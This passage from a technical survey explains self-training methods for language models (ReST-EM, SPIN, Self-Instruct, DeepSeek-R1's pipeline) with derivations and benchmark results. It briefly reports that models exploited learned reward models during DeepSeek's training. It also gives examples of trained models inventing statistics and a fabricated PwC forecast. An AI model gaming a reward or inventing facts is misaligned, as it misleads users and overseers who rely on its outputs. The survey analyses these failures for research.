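Singh and colleagues tested the method on Google's PaLM 2 models. The math problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems with 7,500 for training, and the programming problems came from the introductory part of APPS, which has 2,342. In each round the model wrote 32 solutions to every MATH problem and 64 to every APPS problem. Training used at most 10 correct solutions per problem.

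On MATH, test accuracy rose by 5.94% for the smaller PaLM 2-S and by 6.34% for the larger PaLM 2-L. On APPS, the gains were 5.6% for a small variant and 6.4% for the large model. An earlier study of school mathematics had found that such training helped larger models less, but here the larger model gained more on both benchmarks.

Later rounds helped on MATH but not on APPS. PaLM 2-L scored 41% on MATH after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many samples reached only 40.3%, so the later gains probably did not come just from having more data. The margin is small, though, and in a separate test Singh and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy with 4,000 training questions than with 2,000, which they suspect was random variation between training runs. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the score fell after the second. Accuracy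 on the training problems kept rising, which suggests overfitting on a set a third the size of MATH.

The trained model solved more problems than the base model at every number of samples tested, with the biggest lead usually at one sample. When the most common of 64 answers counted as the model's answer, accuracy on MATH was 48.82%, against 44.02% before training. This differs from the reinforcement-learning results of Yue and colleagues, where the base models overtook the trained ones at large k. (Whether such training adds abilities that the base model lacked is a question for the experiments with random and wrong rewards.)

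Training on MATH also improved accuracy on GSM8K, and the first round of training on APPS improved accuracy on HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems from Chen and colleagues. Singh and colleagues saw no major losses on 23 varied reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Restarting from the pretrained model seems to matter for transfer. Continuing from the previous round's weights gave similar accuracy on APPS but much weaker transfer to HumanEval. Continuing did better in AdaSTaR's comparison, but that comparison measured accuracy only on the kind of task the model had trained on.

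### Problems the filter cannot reach

If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, the chance that 32 tries include at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.99³², or 27.5%. Getting that chance up to 95% would take about 300 tries. Meanwhile, easy problems yield correct solutions in bulk:

| Chance of success per try | Chance of any accepted solution in 32 tries | Average number accepted | Average number kept with a cap of 10 |
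|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 27.5% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 in 10 | 96.6% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 in 2 | almost 100% | 16 | 10 |
| 9 in 10 | almost 100% | 28.8 | 10 |

Without a cap, the easiest problem here supplies 90 times as many targets as the hardest. The cap of 10 reduces this ratio to about 31. Keeping one solution per problem would reduce it to under 4, but the solutions would be less varied. No cap helps with problems the model never solves. On MATH, the model produced a correct solution for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 training questions.

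The sampling settings can make some solutions impossible to generate. Singh and colleagues let the model choose only among its 40 most probable tokens at each position, so it could not produce a solution that needed a less probable token at any point.

ReST can run into the same problem when one threshold applies to every sentence, because a hard sentence may have no translation that clears it. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried keeping the top percentage of translations for each sentence, which guarantees every sentence some targets. The results were about the same, possibly because the best of 100 attempts at a hard sentence can still be a poor translation.

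### One objective for filtering and reinforcement learning

The derivation of ReST-EM divides by P(x), which gives every question the same total weight. The training formula that Singh and colleagues use omits this division, so each question counts in proportion to how often the model solves it, apart from the effect of the cap. This doesn't change the optimum for a single question, but when one model trains on thousands of questions, the easy ones influence it more.

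*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the same division separates two training objectives. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average of P(x), while maximum likelihood raises the average of log P(x). Their gradients are related by

∇ log P(x) = ∇P(x) / P(x)

so maximum likelihood gives a question solved once in 100 tries 100 times the weight that reinforcement learning gives it. ∇ log P(x) also equals the average of ∇ log p(y | x) over successful solutions only, which is the gradient of fine-tuning on accepted samples. To estimate it from N samples, of which K succeed, developers add up the gradients of the successes and divide by K. Dividing by N instead gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

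The paper connects this to pass@k as well:

∇ log P(x) = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The later terms reward a model for succeeding at least occasionally, which matters most on hard questions. Training that divides by K did better than GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind many recent reasoning models, in every experimental setting in the paper. This suggests that neglecting hard questions hurts performance, at least on the tasks in that study.

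Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws samples from a model, discards those that fail a test, and fine-tunes on the rest. What it optimises depends on how many accepted samples each question contributes, so two other papers that seem to disagree about the objective can both be right. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) gives the logarithm of the success probability, which is the objective when developers sample until every question has one accepted solution and all questions therefore weigh the same. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) finds that the method weights each question by its success probability, which favours easy ones. This happens when developers draw a fixed number of samples per question and keep every success. ReST-EM falls in between because it caps the number of solutions kept per question.

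Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, extend this to the whole of a model's training. Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and suitable forms of reinforcement learning all lower the same loss, the average of −log p(y | x), and differ only in where the prompts and the texts y come from. In reinforcement learning, y comes from the successful outputs of some generator. If developers draw N samples per question and average over the successes, a question's weight is

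1 − (1 − P)^N

This is the probability of at least one success, shown in the second column of the table above. With one sample it equals P, which gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and it approaches 1 as the number of samples grows.

STaR without hints and ReST-EM both fit this description, with the previous round's model as the generator. ReST is closely related to the method in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which handles graded scores. Song and colleagues write that method's target as an average, over all thresholds from 0 to 1, of the model's outputs that score above each threshold. ReST instead uses a few thresholds, one after another.

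*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a model that multiplies a row of plus and minus signs, sometimes step by step and sometimes by stating an answer at once. It proves that the first round of STaR amounts to ordinary training on the same two kinds of text in different proportions. Immediate answers are right about half the time, so if step-by-step answers are always right, keeping only the correct samples doubles the odds of working step by step. A model that worked step by step 10% of the time would do so 18% of the time after one round and 64% after four, without producing any new kind of text.

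The generator in the shared loss can be any model. If it is the current student, training on its successes follows the gradient of the student's log P. If it is another model, the student learns to imitate that model's successes, and Song and colleagues note that this generally gives a different update.

### Why model-written solutions can beat human ones

In the PaLM 2 experiments, models trained on their own filtered solutions did better than models trained on the human solutions supplied with MATH and APPS. This comparison was uneven, because people had usually written one solution per problem and the model supplied up to ten. Singh and colleagues therefore took the roughly 5,000 MATH questions the model had solved and trained on one solution to each, either the human one or a randomly chosen model-written one. Training on the model-written solutions still gave better results.

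Singh and colleagues suggest that model-written solutions work better because they are closer to what the model would produce anyway. Correctness is an unlikely reason, since the human solutions should be sound, while the answer check lets through some model solutions with faulty reasoning. The derivation makes the closeness precise using KL divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Between a model's correct solutions and its solutions in general, the divergence is exactly log(1/P), where P is the model's probability of solving the problem. For a problem it solves once in 100 tries, that is 4.6 for the whole text. Human writing has no such limit, and if it differs from the model's by only 0.1 per token, the divergence reaches 20 over a 200-token solution, and much of the training goes into matching somebody's phrasing.

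However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of familiarity. Human solutions to competition problems may be terser and skip steps. The model also wrote its solutions after seeing a few worked examples, and the same examples were in the prompt during training. Its solutions therefore matched the examples' format, which the human solutions may not have done. Either difference could matter even if both kinds of text were equally familiar to the model.

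A second experiment trained PaLM 2-S on solutions by the larger PaLM 2-L. With one solution per question, this worked better than training on human solutions, even though the PaLM 2-L solutions covered fewer questions. With several per question, it also worked better than training on PaLM 2-S's own solutions. This suggests that similarity to the student's own writing isn't all that matters, but PaLM 2-L had also solved more of the questions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of familiarity and coverage. The two models also belong to the same family and probably write alike. A cleaner test would compare training on the human solutions with training on versions that a model had reworded without changing the mathematics.

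The result is also limited because the one-solution comparison left out about 2,500 questions that the model could not solve. Human solutions are probably most useful for those questions, because self-training produces no correct solutions to them.

### Rejection sampling in published pipelines

Laboratories now use rejection sampling as one stage among several. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-documented case, the reasoning model R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek first trained a separate model, R1-Zero, from its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base using only reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. R1 went through four stages: fine-tuning on readable reasoning (the "cold start"), reinforcement learning, rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning,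 and more reinforcement learning.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the cold-start targets included R1-Zero's output after careful filtering and correction by human annotators. DeepSeek reports thousands of cold-start examples, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more than 100,000.

For the third stage, developers sampled from the model near the end of its first reinforcement-learning run. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the resulting training set had about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 samples on writing, role-play and other general tasks. The model generated the reasoning targets itself, but it had already been trained on human-corrected examples and then with large-scale reinforcement learning. A gain from this stage therefore can't be attributed only to filtering the pretrained model's own samples.

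DeepSeek then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on the same 800,000 samples. Training on the reasoning samples was self-training for R1, but distillation from a stronger teacher for a small Llama model.

DeepSeek's choice of rewards follows the difference between the two filters. For reasoning tasks in reinforcement learning, it used only fixed rules, such as checking the final answer or running test cases, because it had seen models exploit learned rewards in large-scale training. For general tasks, which have no such rules, it used reward models. It trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another model, DeepSeek-V3, and kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length so that the score would not simply favour long answers. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in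 the final stage, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B as following the same recipe. Song and colleagues propose eliminating the separate stages. In their controlled experiments, a model with 124 million parameters trained on a changing mixture of fixed text and its own successful outputs solved more reasoning puzzles than a model trained in stages with the same total compute. One batch of such a mixture can contain both human-written and model-written targets, so developers would have to record the origin of each example instead of each stage.

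## SPIN: preferring demonstrations to the model's own answers

In STaR and ReST, a model's own answers become targets if they pass a filter, and the rest are left out of the loss. In SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning), the targets are demonstrations (example answers) from a dataset, and the model's own answers serve only as examples of what to avoid. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a dataset of prompts and demonstrations and a model already trained on it. The model writes its own answer to each prompt, and training then makes the demonstration more probable relative to that answer.

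Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers is common, and normally a person or a judge model compares the two to decide which is preferred. SPIN instead labels the answers by their origin. The dataset's answer is always preferred and the model's own is always rejected, and nobody checks whether the dataset's answer is better.

One prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration answer is that buses have historically been the most popular choice, with a disclaimer about having no access to current data. Before SPIN, the model gave exact percentages, including 55% by car, which Chen and colleagues suspect it made up. After one round of SPIN, it described the options without percentages.

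### From a game to a loss

Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game between two versions of the model. The main player is the version in training, and the opponent is the version from the previous round, p_t. The main player gives every answer a score f(x, y), which should be high for demonstrations and low for the opponent's answers. If y is the demonstration and y′ the opponent's answer, the main player minimises

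average of ℓ( f(x, y) − f(x, y′) ), with ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z))

This logistic function falls as the gap between the scores widens, but never below zero. A linear loss would reward widening the gap without limit.

The next opponent should write answers that get high scores, without moving too far from p_t. It is the distribution p that maximises

average of f(x, y) − λ · KL(p ‖ p_t)

where y now comes from p and λ sets the price of moving away. The solution is

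p(y | x) ∝ p_t(y | x) · exp( f(x, y) / λ )

So far this takes two optimisations, one for the scores and one for the new opponent. SPIN merges them by defining the score through the model's own probabilities, f = λ log( p_θ / p_t ), where θ stands for the weights in training. Putting this into the solution gives p = p_θ, so the trained main player is already the best next opponent. The loss becomes

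L = average of ℓ( λ log[ p_θ(y | x) / p_t(y | x) ] − λ log[ p_θ(y′ | x) / p_t(y′ | x) ] )

At the start of a round, p_θ equals p_t, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2 for every pair. The loss falls when the demonstration gains probability relative to the model's old answer.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for training on preferences, uses the same formula as SPIN. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a software toolkit, implements SPIN as DPO with a reference model p_t that stays frozen during a round and is replaced at the end. DPO assumes that somebody has judged each pair, so a model's answer can win, whereas SPIN always prefers the demonstration. DPO also usually runs once over a fixed set of pairs, while in SPIN the model writes new answers every round.

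### Where training stops

Chen and colleagues prove that if the model's answers already have the same distribution as the demonstrations, p_data, no change to the weights can lower the average loss. Demonstrations and model answers are then interchangeable, so a score gap that lowers the loss on some pairs raises it at least as much on others. If the two distributions differ, training can still lower the loss for some λ. The theorem assumes that the model can represent p_data.

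For the logistic loss, Chen and colleagues also give the exact result of a perfect round:

p(t+1) ∝ p(t) · ( p_data / p(t) )^(1/λ)

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The demonstrations contain A 80% of the time, the model initially produces A 50% of the time, and λ is 2. The first round gives A a weight of √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.632 and B a weight of √(0.5 × 0.2) = 0.316, so the probability of A rises to 0.667. The following rounds give 0.739, 0.771 and 0.786, approaching 0.8 without passing it. If A is right and B is wrong, the model ends up wrong a fifth of the time because the demonstrations are. A correctness filter would have raised the probability of A to 100%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target distribution "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance".

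λ matters more than this example suggests. Each perfect round multiplies the model's distance from the data, measured in log odds, by 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 2, the distance halves. With λ = 1, the model reaches 0.8 in one round, the same value ideal supervised fine-tuning would produce. When λ is below 1, the model overshoots, and when λ is below 0.5, each overshoot is bigger than the last.

Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in every round except the last, where they used 5. At 0.1, a perfectly optimized first round would take the model from 0.5 to 0.999999, and a second would drop it almost to zero. Real training doesn't behave like this, presumably because it takes small steps and stops long before the minimum. The theorem identifies a point where training could stop changing the model, but it doesn't explain the gains in the experiment. It also doesn't rule out that a partly trained model will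 exaggerate whatever distinguishes the demonstrations from its own answers.

### The Zephyr experiment

The starting model was zephyr-7b-sft-full, which Hugging Face had made by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 chat dialogues. Chen and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these dialogues and used the first exchange of each. From the second round on, they added the previous round's pairs to the new ones. They evaluated the models by their average score on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard and by MT-Bench, in which a judge model grades chat answers out of 10.

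| Training | Leaderboard average | Gain over previous round | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | – | 5.94 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 | – |
| One more epoch of supervised fine-tuning | 57.23 | – | – |
| DPO on 62,000 preference pairs | 61.31 | – | – |

In its second round, SPIN scored higher than the DPO model, even though SPIN used no new data and the DPO model was trained on pairs judged by GPT-4. Adding DPO after the fourth round raised the average to 64.05, so the judged pairs still helped. Training for more epochs in the first round did not match the second round's results, which suggests that having the model write new answers helped.

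The shrinking gains are consistent with a ceiling, but Chen and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised λ fifty-fold in the last one, so the model would have changed less even without one.

Over three quarters of the total gain came from two benchmarks. Scores rose from 43.73 to 54.90 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and from 26.76 to 38.97 on GSM8K. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a point.

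### ChatGPT wrote the demonstrations

Chen and colleagues call the demonstrations human-annotated and present SPIN as a way to do without an expert annotator, whether a person or a stronger model such as GPT-4. But their setup section describes UltraChat as dialogues produced with OpenAI's Turbo APIs. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023), which introduced UltraChat, describes how one copy of ChatGPT played the user and another answered.

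The demonstrations read like a chatbot's work. The Southampton answer begins with a chatbot's usual disclaimer. *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) reproduces another demonstration, which it labels human-annotated. The prompt asks for a review of a recently bought garment, and the demonstration reads "I am incapable of purchasing clothes or reviewing them."

The theorem is unaffected, because it holds for any p_data. But in this experiment p_data is the distribution of ChatGPT's answers, so the results show a 7-billion-parameter model moving towards a stronger model's outputs. This is distillation from a stronger teacher, with the student's own answers added as a contrast. SPIN did get more out of demonstrations the student had already trained on, but this isn't evidence that a weak model can become strong without a stronger one. Much of the gain could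 plausibly come from imitating ChatGPT.

SPIN does not check the facts in either answer. After three rounds of training, the model was asked how economic growth in the English town of Horsham compares with that of its neighbours. It says it lacks recent data, much as the demonstration does, but then gives a growth forecast of 2.3% a year and attributes it to a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC. The training rewarded resemblance to ChatGPT's answers, and a model can learn to copy a disclaimer more easily than it can learn to be accurate.

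### When the model's answer is better

SPIN trains the model away from its own answer even when that answer is better than the demonstration. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score both answers to each prompt and found that the model's was equal or better about 30% of the time in every round. This figure includes ties, so the model's answer was strictly better less often than that.

It also depends on what counts as better. In reply to the clothing prompt, the model described a blouse it had "recently purchased". If the task was a writing exercise, that is what the user wanted, but the refusal was more truthful. No label is wrong under the theorem, where the aim is to match the data, but some can be wrong if the aim is to improve the answers.

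*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) tested origin labels in a different setting, always preferring the answers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to those of a smaller one. Training on these labels worked significantly worse than training on GPT-4o's choices. The gap shrank when training compared groups of answers instead of single ones, which would be expected if the larger model's answers are better on average but not every time.

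Yang and colleagues' repair is to prefer whichever answer GPT-4o-mini scores higher. They also add trainable noise to the reference model's probabilities for rejected answers, to keep the student from stalling. Each change helped when they tested it alone. The relabelling gives up SPIN's main attraction, however, because the gain now depends on a stronger model's judgement. (Models that judge their own answers come up later.)

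### Attempts to reproduce the gains

Two groups reran SPIN on the same starting model and got much smaller gains. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a successor called T-SPIN in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, and Yang and colleagues propose one called DNPO. The averages use different benchmarks or scoring rules, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Starting model | SPIN, round by round | Best result of the successor |
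|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 58.1 | 60.8, 62.1, 63.0, 63.2 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | 58.7 | 59.6, 59.0, 58.6 | 61.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | 38.6 | 40.1, 39.8, 41.1, 40.9, 40.6 | 43.5 |

Yang and colleagues used only 20,000 prompts, which may explain part of the difference, but Wang and colleagues used 50,000, as in the original experiment. They also found that supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 demonstrations reached 40.65, about the same as SPIN, and that fine-tuning on all 200,000 reached 42.01. In the original experiment, more fine-tuning made the model worse. That fine-tuning baseline may have been badly tuned, in which case SPIN's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers is much smaller than it seemed.

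The two groups explain the stall in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues attribute it to SPIN's success. As the model's answers approach the demonstrations, the contrast between them disappears, and if the two texts are identical, the loss is the same for any weights. *SPACE* (2025) gives the same explanation and replaces the gap between scores with a loss that treats demonstrations and model answers separately. But two long answers are rarely identical, and when only their distributions match, the average logistic loss still has a single minimum, at the current model. A likelier problem is that the labels are then nearly random, so training on a finite set of pairs fits noise.

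Yang and colleagues instead found that the model's answers barely changed after the first round and stayed far from the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues also found that in the second round, the model gave its own earlier answers higher probability than the demonstrations, which would not happen on average if the two distributions matched. SPIN therefore seems more likely to have stopped improving before it reached the ceiling than to have reached it.

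The loss allows this because it rewards an increase in a demonstration's probability relative to the reference model, and that probability can rise a lot and still be low. In nearly half of the pairs Wang and colleagues examined, the demonstration had the higher reward but the lower probability.

T-SPIN therefore drops the reference model. It also adds a second comparison, which prefers the current model's answer to the starting model's. This is another origin label, because the newer answer is preferred without anyone judging it. The second comparison seems to help, since the average ended at 41.8 without it and 43.5 with it.

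In theory, dropping the reference can undo a round's progress. In the two-response example, with Wang and colleagues' weighting and no second comparison, perfect training would take the model from 0.5 to 0.8 in one round and back to 0.5 in the next. The steady improvement in the experiment must therefore depend on the second comparison, on incomplete training, or on both.

Other successors to SPIN change the opponent in the self-play game. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) mixes the base model into the reference to limit drift, and *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) trains against several earlier versions of the model at once.

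### The same pairs, described as distillation

Some recent work uses SPIN's pairing and explicitly identifies the source of the preferred answers as a teacher model. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collect answers from GPT-5-Chat, briefly fine-tune a small student on them, and then run DPO, preferring the teacher's answers to those the student gave before fine-tuning. They call this black-box distillation, meaning that the student learns from the teacher's text without access to its probabilities.

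Their experiments compared the student's own answers with other sources of rejected answers. GPT-4o scored the results on a scale where 50 means parity with its own answers. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.8 before training, 47.5 after fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, and 49.2 with the full method. The score fell to 48.0 when the rejected answers came from a model of a different family, and to 47.7 when they were deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o-mini. A student apparently learns more from rejecting its own answers than from rejecting bad answers in general. This supports SPIN's use of the model's own answers as the rejected ones, although the target still comes from the teacher.

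When *SODA* replaced the rejected answers partway through training with new ones from the improved student, the score fell to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on when it replaced them. The paper attributes the drop to the new answers no longer being clearly worse than the teacher's. SPIN had gained from new answers, but it also replaced the reference model each round, so the two results may not conflict.

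*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses separate networks for the two players. One network learns to distinguish GPT-5-Chat's answers from the student's, and the student trains by reinforcement learning to produce answers that the first network mistakes for GPT-5-Chat's. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) stabilises this method by also training the first network on old student answers, while the student trains only on new ones. *SODA* matched or beat Ye and Dong's original method in 15 of 16 comparisons, with about a tenth of the training time.

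In these tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 51.8 and GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. The two are unlikely to be equally capable, so the judge's score probably depends heavily on style and presentation. The *SODA* researchers limit their claim to small students. They expect that the answers of a student with around 72 billion parameters would be good enough that the teacher's could no longer be assumed to be better.

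## Self-Instruct: tasks and answers written by the model, without a correctness check

STaR and ReST need a supply of questions, and SPIN needs questions with demonstration answers. Self-Instruct needs only a small starting set of tasks, because the model writes new tasks and then answers them. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used the method to make GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, follow instructions. GPT-3 had only learned to continue text, so it might follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. It wrote the new tasks and answers and was then trained on them.

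### From 175 tasks to 52,000

The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. The model then added to this pool in four steps:

1. **Instructions.** The prompt lists eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and the model continues the list.
2. **Sorting.** With 31 labelled examples in its prompt, the model decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
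3. **Inputs and answers.** For most tasks, the model writes an input if one is needed and then an answer, following examples from other tasks. For classification tasks, it picks the answer first and writes an input to fit. In the usual order, its inputs leaned towards one answer. For a task about detecting grammar errors, for instance, it mostly wrote grammatical sentences.
4. **Filtering.** A new instruction joins the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one is below 0.7. Other rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, instructions that are too long or too short, answers that repeat the input, duplicates, and examples that give different answers to the same input.

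ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share. It is twice the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, possibly with gaps, divided by their total number of words. "List the countries that border France" and "List the countries that border Chad" score 0.83, so only one can enter the pool, although their answers differ. "Write a story about a dog" and "Compose a tale featuring a dog" score 0.5, so both can enter, although they describe the same task.

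None of the rules checks whether an answer is right. The closest is the rule against different answers to the same input, which detects a contradiction without showing which answer is wrong.

Self-Instruct produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples for about $600. For the 11,584 classification tasks, the model wrote the label first and then an input to match it, much as the model in STaR's rationalization is given the answer before it writes the reasoning. The training example doesn't show this order. If such an example is wrong, it is because the model wrote an input that doesn't fit the label, since it never classified an input.

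### What the audit found

One of the researchers checked 200 random instructions, with one example for each:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the answer correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Is everything valid? | 54% |

Some failures are blatant. The model answered "What is your salary?" with a piece of Python code, and when asked which of several people earned the most, it wrote "Highest salary". The audit also seems to have been lenient. One answer that it accepted explains how to tie shoelaces by wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the end. (The human examples have slips too. One that appears in the prompts lists "English" and "German" as country names.)

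### Results

Wang and colleagues tested the trained model on 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written definitions. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely each answer matches a reference answer, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| T5-LM, a pretrained model with 11 billion parameters | 25.7 |
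| GPT-3 trained on data for T0, an earlier instruction-following model | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 trained with Self-Instruct | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001, OpenAI's own instruction-following version | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on other tasks from the same collection | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 trained on those tasks and Self-Instruct data | 51.6 |

Self-Instruct came within a point of InstructGPT-001, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations and private user data. This was impressive for a method that used 175 human examples.

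The researchers also wrote 252 practical tasks, such as drafting emails. Two of the researchers rated the answers without knowing which model had written each one. If answers with minor flaws count as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model was 5% behind InstructGPT-001. With so few tasks, that gap is not much larger than the statistical error.

### How faulty answers can help

The score rose almost sixfold although nearly half the examples were faulty, probably because GPT-3 had mostly been failing at the form of its responses. Wang and colleagues found that before training it usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop at the right point. Extra text lowers a ROUGE-L score sharply. A correct ten-word answer followed by 200 irrelevant words scores 20/220, or 9 out of 100, so GPT-3 could have begun every response with the right answer and still scored about 9. T5-LM scored 25.7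 with a sixteenth of the parameters and no instruction training, and it is unlikely to have contained more knowledge than GPT-3.

The human ratings also depended on whether the model stopped after answering. One task was to complete the aphorism "two things are infinite". The answer "the universe and human stupidity" got a B (acceptable), but the same words followed by repeated lines from another quotation got a C (not acceptable).

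A wrong answer can still be short, respond to the instruction and stop where it should. Training reinforces these features most consistently because they recur throughout the data, while the mistakes vary between examples.

The generation context matters too. GPT-3 wrote its answers with worked examples in the prompt, but the training prompts contain only the task. An ideal fit would therefore give

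p_student(answer | task) = p_GPT-3(answer | examples, task)

apart from the effect of the format rules. In other words, the student learns to behave without examples as GPT-3 already behaved with them. This is self-distillation from better conditions. It also explains why the errors do limited damage, since they are mostly errors that GPT-3 was already making. But it suggests a ceiling, which is GPT-3's accuracy with examples in the prompt. The published comparison tests GPT-3 only without examples, so it doesn't show whether the student got past that.

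Several kinds of evidence could separate learned form from learned knowledge:

- Give the untrained model worked examples and cut its output off after the first answer. If it then matches the trained model, training mainly taught form.
- Score multiple-choice questions by the probability the model gives to each option, so that it doesn't have to write anything.
- Train on answers that have the right form but are wrong. Any gain that remains can't come from their content.
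- See how quickly the gain levels off as the data grows. Form takes few examples to learn, and facts take many.

Wang and colleagues ran only the last of these. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the gain levelled off at a few hundred instructions, far too few to teach much about 119 unseen tasks. On the practical tasks, it did so only after about 16,000, so the model may have had more to learn there than just when to stop.

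### A stronger producer

Wang and colleagues also kept the instructions and inputs but had InstructGPT-003, the best general-purpose model available to them, rewrite all the answers. GPT-3 trained on these answers did 10% better in the human ratings than with the original answers. They write that this "can be regarded as a distillation" of InstructGPT-003. Since only the answers changed, the gain must come from having a different model write them. The new answers were probably both more often correct and better written, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

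*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) made it standard to train on data written by a stronger model. It fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 demonstrations generated with the Self-Instruct method, but OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (InstructGPT-003) wrote all of them, not LLaMA itself (Stanford CRFM, 2023). *Alpaca* reports that the resulting model behaved "qualitatively similarly" to text-davinci-003 in a preliminary evaluation and could be reproduced for under $600.

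The literature soon blurred the difference between self-training and imitation. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, list Self-Instruct among attempts to imitate a stronger model, although Self-Instruct's main experiment trained GPT-3 on GPT-3's own text. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, describe Self-Instruct in the same way and name ChatGPT as the source of Alpaca's data.

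### Does imitation transfer knowledge?

Gudibande and colleagues tested how much a weaker model gains from training on a stronger one's answers. They collected ChatGPT conversations posted online, including about 50,000 from the site ShareGPT, and trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the trained models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse.

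The trained models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before this training and 81% after it. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how two reinforcement-learning methods differ, the trained model used the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

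Imitation worked better on a narrow task. ChatGPT took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and wrote 6,000 similar ones, much as GPT-3 had extended the seed tasks in Self-Instruct.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Pairs in the style of Natural Questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitating one skill is far more feasible than imitating ChatGPT as a whole. That seems right, but the scores may also depend on how answers are phrased. The test accepts only exact matches, so a chatty answer can fail even when it contains the right fact, and the researchers suspect that conversational training conflicts with the benchmarks. The 6,000 pairs can't have covered many of the test answers and may mostly have taught the model to reply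 in a few words. How much this matters depends on whether the test prompts included examples of short answers. The paper says in one place that the prompts included three examples and in another that they included none.

Other evidence suggests that the pessimistic conclusion depends on what the teacher writes, and that students probably learn more from worked solutions than from chat answers. Yue and colleagues later found that training on a stronger model's reasoning extended the range of problems a student could solve at all.

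Ratings of chat answers are less informative. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge and found that the imitation model Vicuna 33B beat text-davinci-003 on 89% of prompts, compared with 89.4% for ChatGPT. But Gudibande and colleagues had found that GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings, so similar win rates can also result from style.

### People write the answers and the model writes the questions

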